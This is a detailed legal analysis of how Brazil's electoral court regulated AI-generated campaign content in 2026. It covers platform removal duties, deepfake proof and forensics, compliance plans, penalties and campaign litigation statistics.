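Paragraphs 4-A to 4-C of Article 28 are new in 2026. They lift the requirement of a court order for four kinds of content:

1. false or technically unproven information that discredits the electronic voting system;
2. incitement to crimes against the democratic state;
3. posts that encourage the overthrow of the constitutional order or a break in democratic normality;
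4. political violence against women.

Boselli and colleagues read the paragraphs as covering only boosted content, because they are exceptions to a paragraph about boosting, though they seem to cover any post when read alone. The TSE seems to agree with the narrower reading, since it describes this duty in its ordinance as applying to sponsored content. An unpaid post claiming that voting machines switched votes in Bahia would come under Article 9-E.

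The words "technically unproven" also mean that the exception for the voting system covers more than lies. An advertisement stating "I don't trust the machines" expresses an opinion, but one claiming that the machines switched votes needs evidence. When a security researcher pays to promote a report of a real flaw, the report is lawful if it contains technical proof, but few moderators can assess such proof.

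When a provider removes content on these grounds, it must tell the user why and offer an appeal. The user can also ask a court to restore the post, but has to prove that it was lawful.

The note welcomed these guarantees as the first of their kind in Brazil's election rules but called them very limited. When a platform removes an ordinary user's unpaid post under Article 9-E, the user has no equally clear right to reasons and an appeal. The TSE partly filled this gap in July by requiring compliance plans to describe channels for contesting decisions in Article 9-E cases too. However, the ordinance requires companies to estimate how quickly they will respond only to people who report posts, not to those whose posts are removed.

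### Fake, anonymous and automated profiles

Article 38-A allows a court to remove an entire profile only if two conditions are met. The user must be demonstrably fake, *apócrifo* (of unattributed authorship) or nonexistent outside the digital world, as with a bot. The profile must also have repeatedly committed electoral crimes or published falsehoods about the electoral process that an electoral court has already recognised as such. The owner has a right to a full defence.

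The draft lacked the condition about repeated wrongdoing, and Boselli and colleagues considered its addition an improvement. The condition protects a harmless parody account from being removed merely because its owner uses an invented name. It could also protect an AI character such as the "grandmother of the backlands", whose endorsement the Alagoas court ordered removed in July, because a single unlawful post is not repeated crime.

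Providers may delete profiles on their own initiative "only" if the profiles are fake, automated or robots. The paragraph of the rules that says this omits the word *apócrifo*, so a real person who posts anonymously seems to have more protection from the platform than from a judge. Taken literally, "only" would also stop a platform from banning a named politician who keeps breaking its terms of use. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 9-E, which makes the platform liable if it leaves certain *accounts* available.

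The note suggests that "unavailability" may mean a temporary block and "removal" a permanent one, which would make the articles compatible. A platform could then block a named user's account during the campaign under Article 9-E but leave permanent removal to a court. The TSE has since made clear that deleting fake profiles is optional for providers. A provider that chooses not to delete them must explain why in its compliance plan and describe any alternative measures.

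### One video, from the post to the copies

Lindbergh Farias's AI football video shows how these duties work in practice. In its complaint, Flávio Bolsonaro's Liberal Party asked for much more than the removal of the unlabelled Instagram post. Mendonça granted only part of the request, according to the TSE judgment:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Remove Farias's post | Granted, with a 24-hour deadline |
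| Stop Farias from reposting it | Granted, unless he adds a clear AI notice |
| Block copies automatically by hash | Refused for the time being |
| Remove the content from all of Meta's platforms | Refused for the time being |
| Warn other platforms | Refused for the time being |

A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets a platform recognise a file when somebody uploads it again. Mendonça worried that broad automatic blocking could remove lawful criticism, journalism or debate about the dispute. Hash matching does not show whether a user has added the missing AI notice in the caption, or whether a journalist has posted the clip to explain why the court condemned it. He was willing to reconsider if the party showed specific copies, coordinated sharing or an attempt to evade the order.

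Suppose a follower had saved the video and reposted it, unlabelled, on 20 August. Under Mendonça's order, the Liberal Party would have to give the court the address of that copy before the judge considered removing it. Article 9-E, however, would require Instagram, which already knew of the decision, to remove substantially equivalent copies without a new order. Instagram could therefore be liable for a copy that the judge had declined to order it to remove.

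The order and Article 9-E are compatible if the order limits only what the judge commands, and Article 9-E is read as a separate duty that the company performs at its own risk. But then Mendonça's caution protects speech much less, because a cautious company will install the filter anyway. It would be better to hold Instagram liable only for unlabelled copies that it knows about. The original was unlawful because it lacked a label, so a labelled copy is not equivalent in that respect.

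TikTok, by contrast, might not be "aware of the decision", because Mendonça refused to warn other platforms. It would then have no duty under the item on copies. It could learn of some decisions from the TSE's public repository of removal orders, but the repository covers falsehoods about the electoral process, so a video about football and militias would probably not be in it. Boselli and colleagues also found the repository incomplete and hard to use in 2024.

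Farias can contest the order, which was only provisional, in the same case. The follower would have to complain to Instagram and then, if necessary, go to court. The Liberal Party can give Mendonça the web addresses of copies and ask him to extend the order to them.

### The argument that liability causes excess removal

Liability can give a platform a financial reason to delete posts that are probably lawful. Suppose a moderator thinks a video has a one-in-ten chance of breaching the deepfake ban, and that a breach would cost the company R$50,000. Leaving the video online then has an expected cost of R$5,000, while the company may earn only a few cents from it.

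Such mistakes mostly harm candidates and voters. Small campaigns probably have the most to lose, because they depend on free posts and may not have a lawyer available on a weekend. Vague terms such as "immediately" and "substantially equivalent" make the problem worse, because a company cannot be confident that it has acted lawfully.

Google and Meta raised concerns about free expression when the Supreme Court weakened Article 19 in 2025. Both have a commercial interest in limiting their liability, but Boselli and colleagues, who support stronger duties for platforms, also warned that wrongly removing legitimate content can distort an election. They proposed clearer procedures for users rather than a return to the old immunity. They also wanted courts to keep requiring a specific order before criticism that merely offends a candidate is removed, as the Supreme Court does for defamation.

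The TSE has replied mostly by setting limits. In the Farias case, its judges endorsed Mendonça's principle of minimum intervention. In the July ordinance, it stated that a plan's targets are not fixed quotas for removing content. Companies must also report on lawful content that their systems wrongly flag. These safeguards are useful, but none of them changes what a company may have to pay if it leaves up a video it should have removed.

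Another defence is that a court order often comes too late. In June, Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques compared the court's preparations to those of a country that prepares for tsunamis while hoping none will come, Coutinho reported. The risk of delay supports fast removal of a forged announcement, on the eve of the vote, that a candidate has withdrawn, but it is a weaker argument for making platforms liable for a missing label on a cartoon in August.

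There is little public evidence about how much lawful content platforms removed in 2026. VigIA found many unlabelled AI items, which suggests that platforms were not deleting everything doubtful. But researchers who collect posts online cannot count those already deleted, so the same platforms could have left too much unlawful content online while also removing too much lawful content.

### Compliance plans

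Article 125-B requires a provider's compliance plan to set out measures, measurable indicators, deadlines and expected results for each duty under the resolution. A promise to "fight disinformation" is not enough, but a company could commit to carrying out a stated percentage of court orders on time and explain how it will measure this.

In March, Boselli and colleagues called the plans an undeniable advance but said the resolution did not clearly require companies to publish them and seemed to cover only companies that sold election advertising. The TSE addressed both problems in its ordinance, published on 30 July. Each plan must have a public part, and networks that refuse political advertising, messaging services with public channels and generative AI services must also file one. The duty generally applies to companies with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, with exceptions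 for services such as e-mail and non-profit encyclopaedias.

Companies may keep technical details confidential, but must publish each measure's existence, purpose and overall result. Chatbot providers must test whether users can get around their safeguards, including those against recommending candidates, but the specific results stay confidential and need not appear in the final report. Voters will therefore have to rely on outside audits such as ITS Rio's to learn how well the safeguards work.

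A plan must describe an automatic mechanism for the ban around voting day and controls against errors caused by location or system clocks. The ordinance does not make clear whether the ban starts at 8:00 or 17:00 on Thursday, so platforms could program different starting times.

The main weakness was timing. Companies had until 16 August, the day the campaign began, to file. If the court asks for changes, a company has at least ten business days to respond, so even a request sent on 17 August would have allowed it to wait until the end of the month. MidiaNews' *TSE aperta fiscalização de big techs; tempo e equipe são gargalos* (2026) reported that time and staff were likely bottlenecks, and that the court did not answer a question about the size of its review team. Boselli told the newspaper that the plans could be a laboratory for Brazil and the world, but that full compliance might not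 be possible in this election.

The penalties are also uneven. A company that files its plan on time gets provisional permission to sell election advertising, whatever the plan's quality, and loses that permission if the court eventually declares the plan unfit. That penalty does not affect a company that does not sell such advertising. If such a company fails to file, the TSE can name it publicly and demand the same information directly, and candidates, parties or prosecutors can bring a case. But a thin plan filed on time could easily remain in place through the whole campaign.

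Jornal de Brasília's *TSE afrouxa regras para big techs em nova versão de portaria* (2026) reported that the final ordinance was looser than an earlier version and concentrated decisions in Nunes Marques. As president of the court, he decides whether a company may withhold information, whether to order an audit and whether a plan is adequate. This may be faster than sending each dispute to the seven justices, but it makes supervision depend heavily on one person, who had voted to keep the old Article 19.

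Companies must report on how they carried out their plans by 19 December, 55 days after the runoff. The reports must include the number of moderation measures by category and any important departures from the plan. They can help the court improve its rules for the next election, but they come too late to correct a platform's conduct in this one.

### Cooperation agreements and political advertising

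The TSE also sought voluntary cooperation. On 16 July, Nunes Marques met representatives of Meta, X, Telegram, TikTok, Kwai, LinkedIn and Google, and the companies signed memorandums of understanding, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that list, although Google, Meta and X have their own chatbots or ones from affiliated companies.

The agreements with Google, TikTok and Kwai aim to spread official information, improve media literacy and contain disinformation. In the TSE's *Memorando de Entendimento n° 23/2026* (2026), X offered to cooperate within its "technical and commercial possibilities", which leaves it considerable room to decide what it can do. Such agreements may speed up contact between judges and companies, but they do not replace the duties in the resolution.

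InfoMoney's *Big techs apresentam medidas para combater fake news em meio a cobrança* (2026) reported that platforms were announcing their election measures by early August. Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says* describes a civil-society survey of nine social networks and messaging services and five AI products. The survey found problems with access to the rules, reporting channels and transparency about measures for Brazil. Grok and Llama had no identifiable election policy. ChatGPT and Claude had one, but their developers published too little about risk assessments, audits and whether the safeguards worked. The survey assessed the companies' policies, not how well they enforced them.

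The companies also differ on political advertising. Meta sells it and provides a field for declaring the use of AI. Google stopped accepting it in Brazil in May 2024, after the 2024 amendment increased the duties of companies that sell it. X does not allow political or electoral boosting in Brazil, according to its memorandum with the court, and TikTok also bans political advertising.

Refusing political advertising reduces a company's legal risk, but it removes a lawful way for little-known candidates to reach voters. A ban works only if the company can recognise political advertisements, and Boselli and colleagues cited a 2024 test in which TikTok failed to enforce its own. Under the TSE ordinance, a company that carries paid election content despite its ban has the same duties as one that sells it openly, unless its plan documents that it had already taken careful steps to prevent this.

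## Proving AI use and punishing it

A platform can take down a suspicious recording within minutes, but a judge must decide whether AI made it before fining the person who posted it. Normally the complainant has to prove that AI was used. Since March 2026, Article 9-I of the advertising resolution has allowed the judge to make the accused prove that the content is lawful.

### When the burden of proof shifts

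Article 9-I of the TSE's rules lets judges shift the burden of proof to the accused when proving digital manipulation would be "excessively onerous" for the complainant. Judges who do so must give reasons. The accused must then show how and at which stages of production they used AI, and that the information is true. The article covers complaints about labels, falsehoods, deepfakes and platforms' duties.

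The requirement of truth makes more sense for a recorded confession, which either happened or did not, than for a jingle or a labelled cartoon, which does not report a fact. Truth is no defence to the deepfake ban, so a campaign that honestly explains how it made a video may be admitting a breach. Because a breach can lead to a criminal investigation, the accused has a reason to stay silent, even if that means losing the complaint.

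Article 373 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure already let judges shift the burden of proof, unless the other side would find it impossible or excessively difficult to meet. Article 9-I lacks this limit, but electoral judges could still apply it because the Code fills gaps in electoral procedure.

It is less clear which cases Article 9-I covers. It applies to *representações*, which usually means the fast complaints that end in content being removed or a fine. But the 1990 law on ineligibility uses the same word for the abuse-of-power action, according to a passage reproduced by TRE-MT, the regional court of Mato Grosso. A lawyer could ask for the burden of proof to be reversed in a case that could remove someone from office. Judges should probably refuse, because a politician should not lose an elected office for failing to find an old file.

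### A fake recording with a known maker

Suppose a campaign consultant posts a recording in which a rival candidate for governor seems to accept a bribe. The candidate knows she never said the words, but the best evidence is on the consultant's computer. Shifting the burden of proof to the consultant is fair here because he knows whether the audio came from a real call or a voice generator. If the call was real, he can produce the original file and say who recorded it. If he offers nothing, the judge can rule against him without waiting for a conclusive expert report.

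The accused may say that a stranger sent him the recording. That is a poor excuse for a campaign, which has a duty of care over what it publishes, but a better one for a voter who only forwarded the file and never had access to the original.

### A genuine recording that its subject calls fake

Suppose a driver records a candidate for state deputy offering jobs in exchange for votes. The driver sends the recording to a cousin on WhatsApp and then loses his phone. A rival posts the cousin's copy, and the candidate complains that it is an unlabelled deepfake. Nobody used AI, but if the judge shifts the burden of proof to the rival, the rival must explain at which stages it was used.

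Boselli and colleagues warned about this kind of "impossible proof" and thought campaigns might challenge authentic material in bad faith to burden their opponents. Simple editing apps keep no technical record that an expert could audit, and neither do many AI generators. Boselli and colleagues accepted that shifting the burden could be useful, but wanted judges to do it cautiously and give rigorous reasons.

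Without the original file, the rival can still build a decent case:

| Evidence | What it supports | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's testimony | Who made the recording, and where | He may have a political motive |
| The cousin's WhatsApp chat | The recording existed by a certain date | It does not show how anyone made it |
| Other people at the meeting | The conversation took place | They may not remember the exact words |
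| A longer version of the recording | The words fit the conversation around them | Someone could have altered one sentence |

Even the original would not settle everything, since a person can play a fake aloud and record it on a phone.

A judge can limit abuse by asking the candidate for some evidence before shifting the burden of proof. The candidate can easily say whether she was at the meeting and which words she disputes. If she admits she was there but will not say what she talked about, it is hard to believe that proving her case is excessively onerous. Timing is the harder problem, because an accused person normally has two days to answer a complaint, and a false complaint may achieve its purpose if it keeps a genuine recording offline for the last weekend before the vote.

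### What forensic examiners can establish

Examiners look for traces that AI leaves in a file. Pesquisa FAPESP describes how Mateus de Padua Vicente, a doctoral student at the Recod.ai laboratory in Campinas, analysed a video of an explosion in the port of Haifa. His tools picked out frames that were probably artificial. The smoke was too smooth, its lighting did not match the position of the sun, and the picture blurred just as the explosion happened. He concluded that the video was probably false.

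In the video of Lebanon's president, the laboratory found unnatural facial movements and a watch that changed model. A judge should prefer evidence like the watch, because anyone can check it. Blur is weaker evidence, since compression can also blur a genuine video.

Voice messages are harder to examine. The tool Vicente described works only on still images. A voice message has no visual details to check, such as a watch or a shadow, and WhatsApp's compression removes some of the fine detail detectors could use. Comparing the voice with authentic samples doesn't solve the problem, because a good clone also sounds like the person.

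Little evidence exists for estimating how accurate detectors were in 2025 and 2026, especially on WhatsApp audio in Portuguese. Boselli and colleagues warned about detectors' error rates without giving percentages, and considered the tools especially unreliable as the only expert evidence. The Campinas researchers did not give the magazine an error rate for their tools. Vicente said that real cases expose limitations that do not appear in research datasets, so accuracy measured on those datasets may be too optimistic. A court that receives a detector's result on a voice message should ask for the detector's error rate on compressed Portuguese speech, because a rate from clean English recordings could be badly wrong.

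VigIA's researchers found AI in about 95% of the suspicious items they had analysed by late September. This figure does not measure how accurate their detection was, because nobody had an independent record of which items used AI.

Even a fairly good detector can mislead a court. If 20 of 100 disputed recordings are fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes but also flags 10% of genuine recordings would flag 18 fakes and 8 genuine recordings. Almost a third of the flagged recordings would be genuine, and a judge who relied on the detector alone would wrongly punish the eight people who posted them.

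### Universities, the Attorney General's office and the advisory council

Article 9-J lets electoral courts sign agreements with universities and other bodies that employ specialists in digital forensics and AI, who can work on election cases. Candidates and parties do not have to hire their own experts from these institutions. Boselli and colleagues expected such agreements to lead to faster and better-reasoned decisions. The agreements could also reduce the need to shift the burden of proof, because proving manipulation may no longer be excessively onerous if a university examines the file for the court at no cost to the complainant.

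The TSE's other initiatives in August 2026 focused mainly on guidance and prevention. On 3 August, Nunes Marques signed an agreement on good practice in using AI in elections with the Attorney General's office (AGU), which represents the federal government in court (TSE, 2026). The agreement aims to promote transparency and reduce the risk of manipulation (Correio do Povo, *TSE e AGU vão lançar guia para orientar uso da inteligência artificial*, 2026). The TSE and AGU planned to produce a guide for public bodies, parties, candidates and platforms (O Dia, *Tribunal Eleitoral e AGU vão lançar guia para uso de IA*, 2026).

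A guide can help a small campaign that has no lawyer, but it does not change what anyone must prove. The choice of partner was a little awkward, because the AGU serves the executive, whose head was running for re-election. The TSE and the AGU had worked together before, under a technical cooperation agreement (*Acordo de Cooperação Técnica*) that dates from Alexandre de Moraes's presidency of the court.

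On 4 August, the TSE (2026) created an advisory council on information integrity and the 2026 elections. One of its ten seats is for a specialist in technology and AI. The others cover fields such as organised crime, public health and diplomacy. The council can study the misuse of AI and write technical notes for the court's president, but it does not examine evidence in individual cases. Under the ordinance, members were to be chosen later and meet monthly from August, which allowed about three meetings before the runoff. The council's term ends on 31 December unless the president extends it.

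Two agreements with companies may have had more practical effect. TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026) announced that ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice generation, would help create a list of "forbidden voices" belonging to candidates and electoral authorities. Fake audio is hard to prove afterwards, so it makes sense to stop people from generating it, though they can switch to another company's tool. The court also planned a campaign with YouTube to promote a tool that finds videos using candidates' images without permission, according to Meio News' *TSE e Google fecham acordo para identificar uso ilegal de IA* (2026). That tool could help candidates find fakes, but not avatars they had authorised, which the deepfake ban also covers.

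### The penalties in order

| Penalty | Legal basis | Size or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Article 9-B of the advertising resolution | The content or communication service goes offline |
| Fine | Article 57-D of Law 9.504 | R$5,000 to R$30,000 |
| Criminal liability | Article 323 of the Electoral Code | Two months to a year of detention, or a criminal fine |
| Loss of registration or mandate | Article 22 of Complementary Law 64 of 1990 | Also eight years of ineligibility |

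Under the TSE's 2024 amendment, a judge can impose the Article 57-D fine even if the deepfake or harmful falsehood is removed.

**Fines.** Article 57-D deals mainly with free expression online and the ban on anonymous campaigning, so it was unclear whether it could be used to fine candidates who post deepfakes under their own name. In a decision published in April 2025, the TSE held that the fine can apply to insulting, defamatory or knowingly false advertising as well as to anonymous campaigning. The R$15,000 fine in the Fortaleza case was near the middle of the permitted range.

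The clause on combining removal with a fine does not mention the labelling rule, Article 57-D does not deal with labels, and the court may not invent penalties. A fine for a missing label alone therefore has a weaker legal basis than removal.

TSE's *Resolução nº 23.610, de 18 de dezembro de 2019* (2019) sets a separate fine for early campaigning of R$5,000 to R$25,000, or the cost of the advertising if that is higher. The cost-based alternative can raise the fine for a row of billboards, but it has little effect on the fine for an AI video that costs almost nothing to make. A candidate who benefits from someone else's advertising pays only if there is proof that the candidate knew about it beforehand.

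**Criminal liability.** Article 323 makes it a crime to knowingly spread false claims about parties or candidates that could influence voters. A deepfake that contains only true statements may therefore be unlawful advertising but not a crime under this article. The same penalties apply to anyone who produces, offers or sells a video with untrue content about candidates, so an editor who makes a fake for a client can be liable without posting it. That clause does not mention audio, so the maker of a fake telephone call might escape it, but anyone who knowingly publishes the call during the campaign can still commit the main offence.

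**Loss of office.** Since 2024, breaching the ban on falsehoods or deepfakes has counted as an abuse for which a politician can lose their registration or mandate. The 1990 law also bars people who contributed to the abuse from standing in elections held in the following eight years.

### The resolution on electoral offences

The TSE extended the heaviest penalty on the day it passed the 2026 amendment. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.757* (2026) changed the court's separate resolution on electoral offences so that using synthetic content "in violation of electoral rules" now counts as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, may also count as abuse of political and economic power.

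The new text is broader than the 2024 version because it refers to electoral rules in general, so it could cover a missing label or a harmless AI cartoon posted the day before the vote. Nobody should lose a mandate over one such cartoon, because the 1990 law requires judges to consider how serious the circumstances were. A campaign that paid for hundreds of unlabelled attack videos would be at greater risk of that penalty.

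The 2026 resolution is also more careful about the term "abuse of political power", because it lets the judge decide whether the term fits. The 2024 text applies it automatically, even to a challenger who holds no public office, which is odd because such abuse normally involves using one.

### Fines that are too low and removals that are too slow

The maximum fine, R$30,000, is small for a well-funded campaign. Lindbergh Farias's AI football video had 30,600 views when it reached the TSE, so the maximum fine would have cost about one real per view. For a video with five million views, it would cost less than one centavo per view, which a campaign could reasonably treat as an advertising expense. Congress set the range of fines in 2009, and prices have more than doubled since then.

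The minimum fine of R$5,000 is about three times the monthly minimum wage, which is a lot for a voter who posted one bad joke. Critics are right that fines are too low for campaigns, but raising the whole range would also make them harsher for ordinary people. A better law would link the fine to a video's reach or the campaign's budget, though only Congress could make that change.

Removal from office can take years. The TSE's official journal records that in June 2026 the court was still rejecting motions for clarification in two abuse-of-power actions over the 2018 presidential election. It had decided the main question in 2021, almost three years into the four-year term.

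Loss of office is also drastic because it overrides the voters' choice. Judges may hesitate to remove a governor over a video that probably changed few votes, and a penalty they rarely use will deter little. But if a campaign wins narrowly after spreading a forged confession in the last week, a fine leaves the winner in office. Removal is easier to justify in that case, especially if evidence shows the candidate ordered the forgery.

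It is unclear whether any Brazilian politician has been removed from office over AI content. Those elected in October 2026 do not take office until January or February 2027, so any case so far would most likely involve someone who won in the 2024 municipal elections.

Politicians can lose a seat over a video. In a Rio Grande do Sul case published by the federal prosecution service (MPF), a judge annulled an elected councillor's diploma (the certificate of election) and barred him from standing for eight years for posting a video with disinformation and obscene gestures aimed at a female opponent. The regional court partly allowed his appeal, but its summary, which does not mention AI, still lists the loss of the diploma and the ineligibility.

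The court has one remedy between a fine and removal from office. Under Article 9-D, it can order a platform to promote a correction free of charge, with the same reach as the original paid post. This addresses the harm more directly than a fine because a similar audience sees accurate information. But the remedy applies only to paid posts with falsehoods that could damage the integrity of the electoral process. A candidate defamed by an unpaid deepfake would have to seek the ordinary right of reply.

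## AI disputes in the 2026 campaign and after the vote

The 2026 presidential race produced a record number of lawsuits about online campaigning, some of them over AI content. It is hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused, because most published counts also include disputes unrelated to AI. After the runoff, Flávio Bolsonaro rejected the result and Lula complained of foreign interference through digital platforms, but no documented evidence shows that AI content changed the outcome.

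### Decisions on deepfakes

The legal-search company Jusbrasil and IDP's observatory on elections and technology found 403 electoral-court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356% increase in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026*.

An increase of 356% makes the 2026 figure about 4.6 times the earlier one. The two figures cannot add up to more than 403, so if the earlier one covers a single year, it is at most about 72 and the 2026 figure at most about 330. A count that low would be surprising for 2024, because Azevedo's dissertation examined 101 regional-court judgments from that year's elections alone, although some of them may not have been about deepfakes or may date from 2025. A comparison with 2025 would fit the total more easily but be less informative, since Brazil had no national or municipal elections that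 year.

The number of decisions also differs from the number of deepfakes. Evandro Leitão's TikTok video of Tom Cruise and other celebrities, from the 2024 elections, led to at least four decisions. The last came in May 2026, so the video could add to the 2026 total. Decisions that reject a complaint, such as the TSE's refusal to act against the AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro, presumably count too.

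The type of election can also affect how many decisions a database contains. Complaints in a municipal race start before a local judge, while those in a presidential race start at the TSE. If a database covers the higher courts better than the local ones, it will contain more decisions from a general election even if the number of disputes is the same.

### Wider counts of online disputes

Meio News reported that the TSE had registered 804 technology-related actions on the presidential race by 21 October. In *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, written for the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo, Spagnuolo (2026) counted cases in all the electoral courts. A Folha de S.Paulo survey, republished in Bahia Notícias' *Lula e Flávio acionaram TSE quase mil vezes durante a campanha eleitoral*, covered everything the Lula and Flávio campaigns filed at the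 TSE.

| What the count covers | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-related actions on the presidential race | 388 | 325 | 804, to 21 October |
| Disinformation and digital-advertising cases in all electoral courts | – | about 3,400 | 9,571, to 1 October |
| Those cases as a share of all electoral cases | – | 4.1% | 11.4% |
| Actions by the Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro campaigns | – | – | 999, from 16 August to 25 October |

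None of these counts covers only AI cases. The "technology-related" cases include the dispute over WhatsApp channels, and most of the cases in Spagnuolo's total concern irregular advertising on social networks and elsewhere online, including paid promotion ("boosting") of posts that may involve no AI.

The figures for earlier elections are another reason for caution. The number of technology-related actions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2022, though campaigns are unlikely to have used less technology in 2022. The count seems to depend heavily on which disputes the campaigns' lawyers choose to take to court.

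The increase in digital cases does not seem to come from a general rise in lawsuits. Spagnuolo's percentages imply about 84,000 electoral cases of all kinds by 1 October 2026, compared with about 83,000 at the same point in 2022. Digital cases grew by about 6,200, while all other cases fell by several thousand. Lawyers may have challenged more posts and fewer billboards and leaflets because the campaigns had moved online.

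Some of the growth in AI litigation also comes from new rules, and would have happened even if campaigns had used no more AI than before. In 2022 the advertising resolution had no detailed rules on AI labels or deepfakes, so lawyers had to challenge a fabricated video as false or insulting advertising. Since 2024 they have also been able to complain about a missing label, even on a truthful video.

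### How the campaigns multiplied their lawsuits

The presidential campaigns filed at least 470 actions in the 50 days up to the first round, about 9 a day, and 529 in the three weeks of the runoff campaign, about 25 a day.

A TSE justice, speaking anonymously, told Folha that the total of 999 actions was excessive and that the campaigns filed separate requests about the same episode. Instead of filing one action to have a post removed from X, Instagram and Facebook, they filed one for each platform. If every dispute had produced three actions, the total would represent only 333 disputes. The actual number of disputes is unknown, but it must be between 333 and 999.

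In mid-October the TSE called in the campaigns' representatives and warned that so much litigation could lead to conflicting rulings and restrict public debate. Crítica's *TSE alerta campanhas sobre guerra jurídica e redes sociais* (2026) reported that the court had registered 162 *recursos* since the first round, more than triple the number in the same period of 2022. *Recursos* normally means appeals, but the newspaper may have used it for legal filings in general. If so, the warning had little effect, because the two campaigns must have filed at least 367 more actions in the last 12 days before the runoff.

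The court had already issued conflicting rulings on "Exército do Lula", a pro-Lula WhatsApp channel with more than four million participants, run by the federal deputy André Janones. Justice Villas Bôas Cueva, who handles abuse-of-power actions as the court's inspector-general, refused Flávio Bolsonaro's request to take it down. Nunes Marques then ordered it taken down, Cueva restored it, and Nunes Marques blocked it again until Lula's campaign registered it. This dispute would add at least four rulings to a count of the court's decisions, though none of them was about AI.

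### What the AI cases were about

On the morning of the TSE's 1 September ruling, Maia (2026) wrote in *Deepfakes impulsionam judicialização nas campanhas de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro* that deepfakes were driving litigation by both campaigns and that the judgment might reduce the tension. The campaigns later sued each other more often, but this doesn't show that the ruling failed, because a two-person runoff would probably have increased litigation anyway.

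Politicians on both sides had to take down attacks made with AI. Lindbergh Farias, from Lula's party, had to remove a football video, and Flávio Bolsonaro had to remove a deepfake of Lula's son Fábio Luís.

The best-known case of a false endorsement is the Jair Bolsonaro avatar, which the TSE left alone. In a state race, the regional court of Alagoas ordered the removal of the AI-generated "grandmother of the backlands". Unlike the avatar, which relied on a famous politician's authority, the grandmother could make it look as though ordinary people supported the candidate.

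Jornal de Brasília reported that more than 50 deepfake cases were pending on 1 September and that their subjects included polls that never took place. An accuser can challenge such polls without using the AI rules, because Law 9.504 already makes it a crime to publish a fraudulent poll. For example, if a video shows a cloned news presenter announcing an invented 20-point lead for a candidate, a lawyer can challenge only the number, and a search for the word "deepfake" might then miss the case.

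AI scams mostly fall outside the electoral courts, even when they use a politician's face. A fake video of Lula offering a government benefit for a fee is meant to get money, so the police and the ordinary courts would normally deal with it. It becomes an electoral matter if someone uses it to turn voters against him. Counts of election lawsuits therefore leave out much of the deception that fact-checkers record.

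Many of the runoff disputes were about ordinary political claims that did not require AI. Lula's side told voters that Flávio's planned spending cuts, the *tesouraço* (roughly, "big scissors"), would reduce social programmes such as the Bolsa Família cash transfer and the Farmácia Popular, which supplies medicines. Flávio's lawyers challenged these messages. Nunes Marques also took down a post by Lula's wife, Janja, which said Flávio would "destroy" women's rights. Lula's lawyers stopped radio and television advertisements about Fábio Luís and the lobbyist Roberta Luchsinger, whose names had come up in investigations into social-security fraud.

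### How often the campaigns won

The Folha survey followed the runoff actions through the TSE's public case records and included decisions up to 4 November.

| Campaign | Actions in the runoff | Full or partial wins | Success rate | Advertisements suspended or content removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flávio Bolsonaro | 286 | 78 | 27% | at least 65 |
| Lula | 243 | 75 | 31% | at least 63 |

About five in six victories led to a removal or a suspension. Actions not counted as victories were not necessarily defeats, since some may still have been pending on 4 November and others may have lost their purpose after the vote. The survey also counts a partial victory as a win, so a campaign that asked for ten measures and got one would appear successful.

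Critics accused Nunes Marques of favouring Flávio Bolsonaro during the campaign. The similar success rates are some evidence against this, and the four-point gap, which favours Lula, could easily be due to chance. But the rates give every victory equal weight, even though blocking a WhatsApp channel with four million participants matters far more than deleting one post. They also combine the decisions of several justices. Testing for bias would require comparing how the same justice treated similar requests from each side.

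These figures cover every kind of dispute, so they do not show how often judges ordered the removal of AI content. Individual cases give a rough idea of speed, which varied a great deal. Farias's video was two months old when the full court confirmed the order against it on 14 August. The ruling on the avatar came about five weeks after the convention. Neisser's estimate of an hour or two does not fit the cases that produced the main AI rulings, though it may be realistic for an obvious fake in the last days of a campaign.

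### Lula's complaint against Meta

In the runoff, Lula's legal team focused on Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, accusing it of interfering in the election by limiting the reach of the president's posts. On 16 October the full TSE upheld an order that barred Meta from artificially reducing the reach of either candidate's content or restricting their accounts.

TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, with Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze as rapporteur, describes 17 measures that Meta had to carry out by the end of the runoff or pay a daily fine. The case covered more than reach. Lula's coalition also complained about:

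- its advertising account and the boosting of its posts;
- a network of profiles it considered inauthentic;
- the labelling of synthetic content;
- an AI tool;
- election advertisements bought by people other than candidates and parties.

After the runoff, Bellizze found that Meta had complied only in part and late. He upheld the complaint in part and imposed a coercive fine, which punishes disobedience to a court order. The fine came in November, too late to restore the equal treatment that the order was meant to secure in October. He also held that the case did not end with the election, because the court still had to deal with Meta's compliance and its consequences. Otherwise a platform could delay until voting day and then argue that the judge had nothing left to decide.

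The opinion does not establish that Meta suppressed Lula's posts. Bellizze wrote that the complaint aimed to end *any* unequal treatment and secure equal conditions until the runoff, which a court can do without first finding that any unequal treatment occurred. Proving suppression would probably require Meta's internal data and an expert to interpret it, but Bellizze wrote that a fast-track complaint has no room for expert examination or complex technical evidence, and that accusers must submit proof of the irregularity with the complaint.

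The stricter reading could also make AI manipulation harder to prove, because accusers could not ask for an expert in the fast complaint. The university specialists whom courts can bring in under Article 9-J could then help mainly in abuse-of-power actions. A judge could avoid this result by treating a short laboratory report on one recording as simple evidence, but months of data from a recommendation system would be hard to treat that way. The difficulty of proving manipulation without an expert would also give judges more reason to shift the burden of proof to the accused.

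### The abuse-of-power actions

By 21 October Cueva had admitted 12 abuse-of-power actions, which carry the heaviest penalties, over the presidential race.

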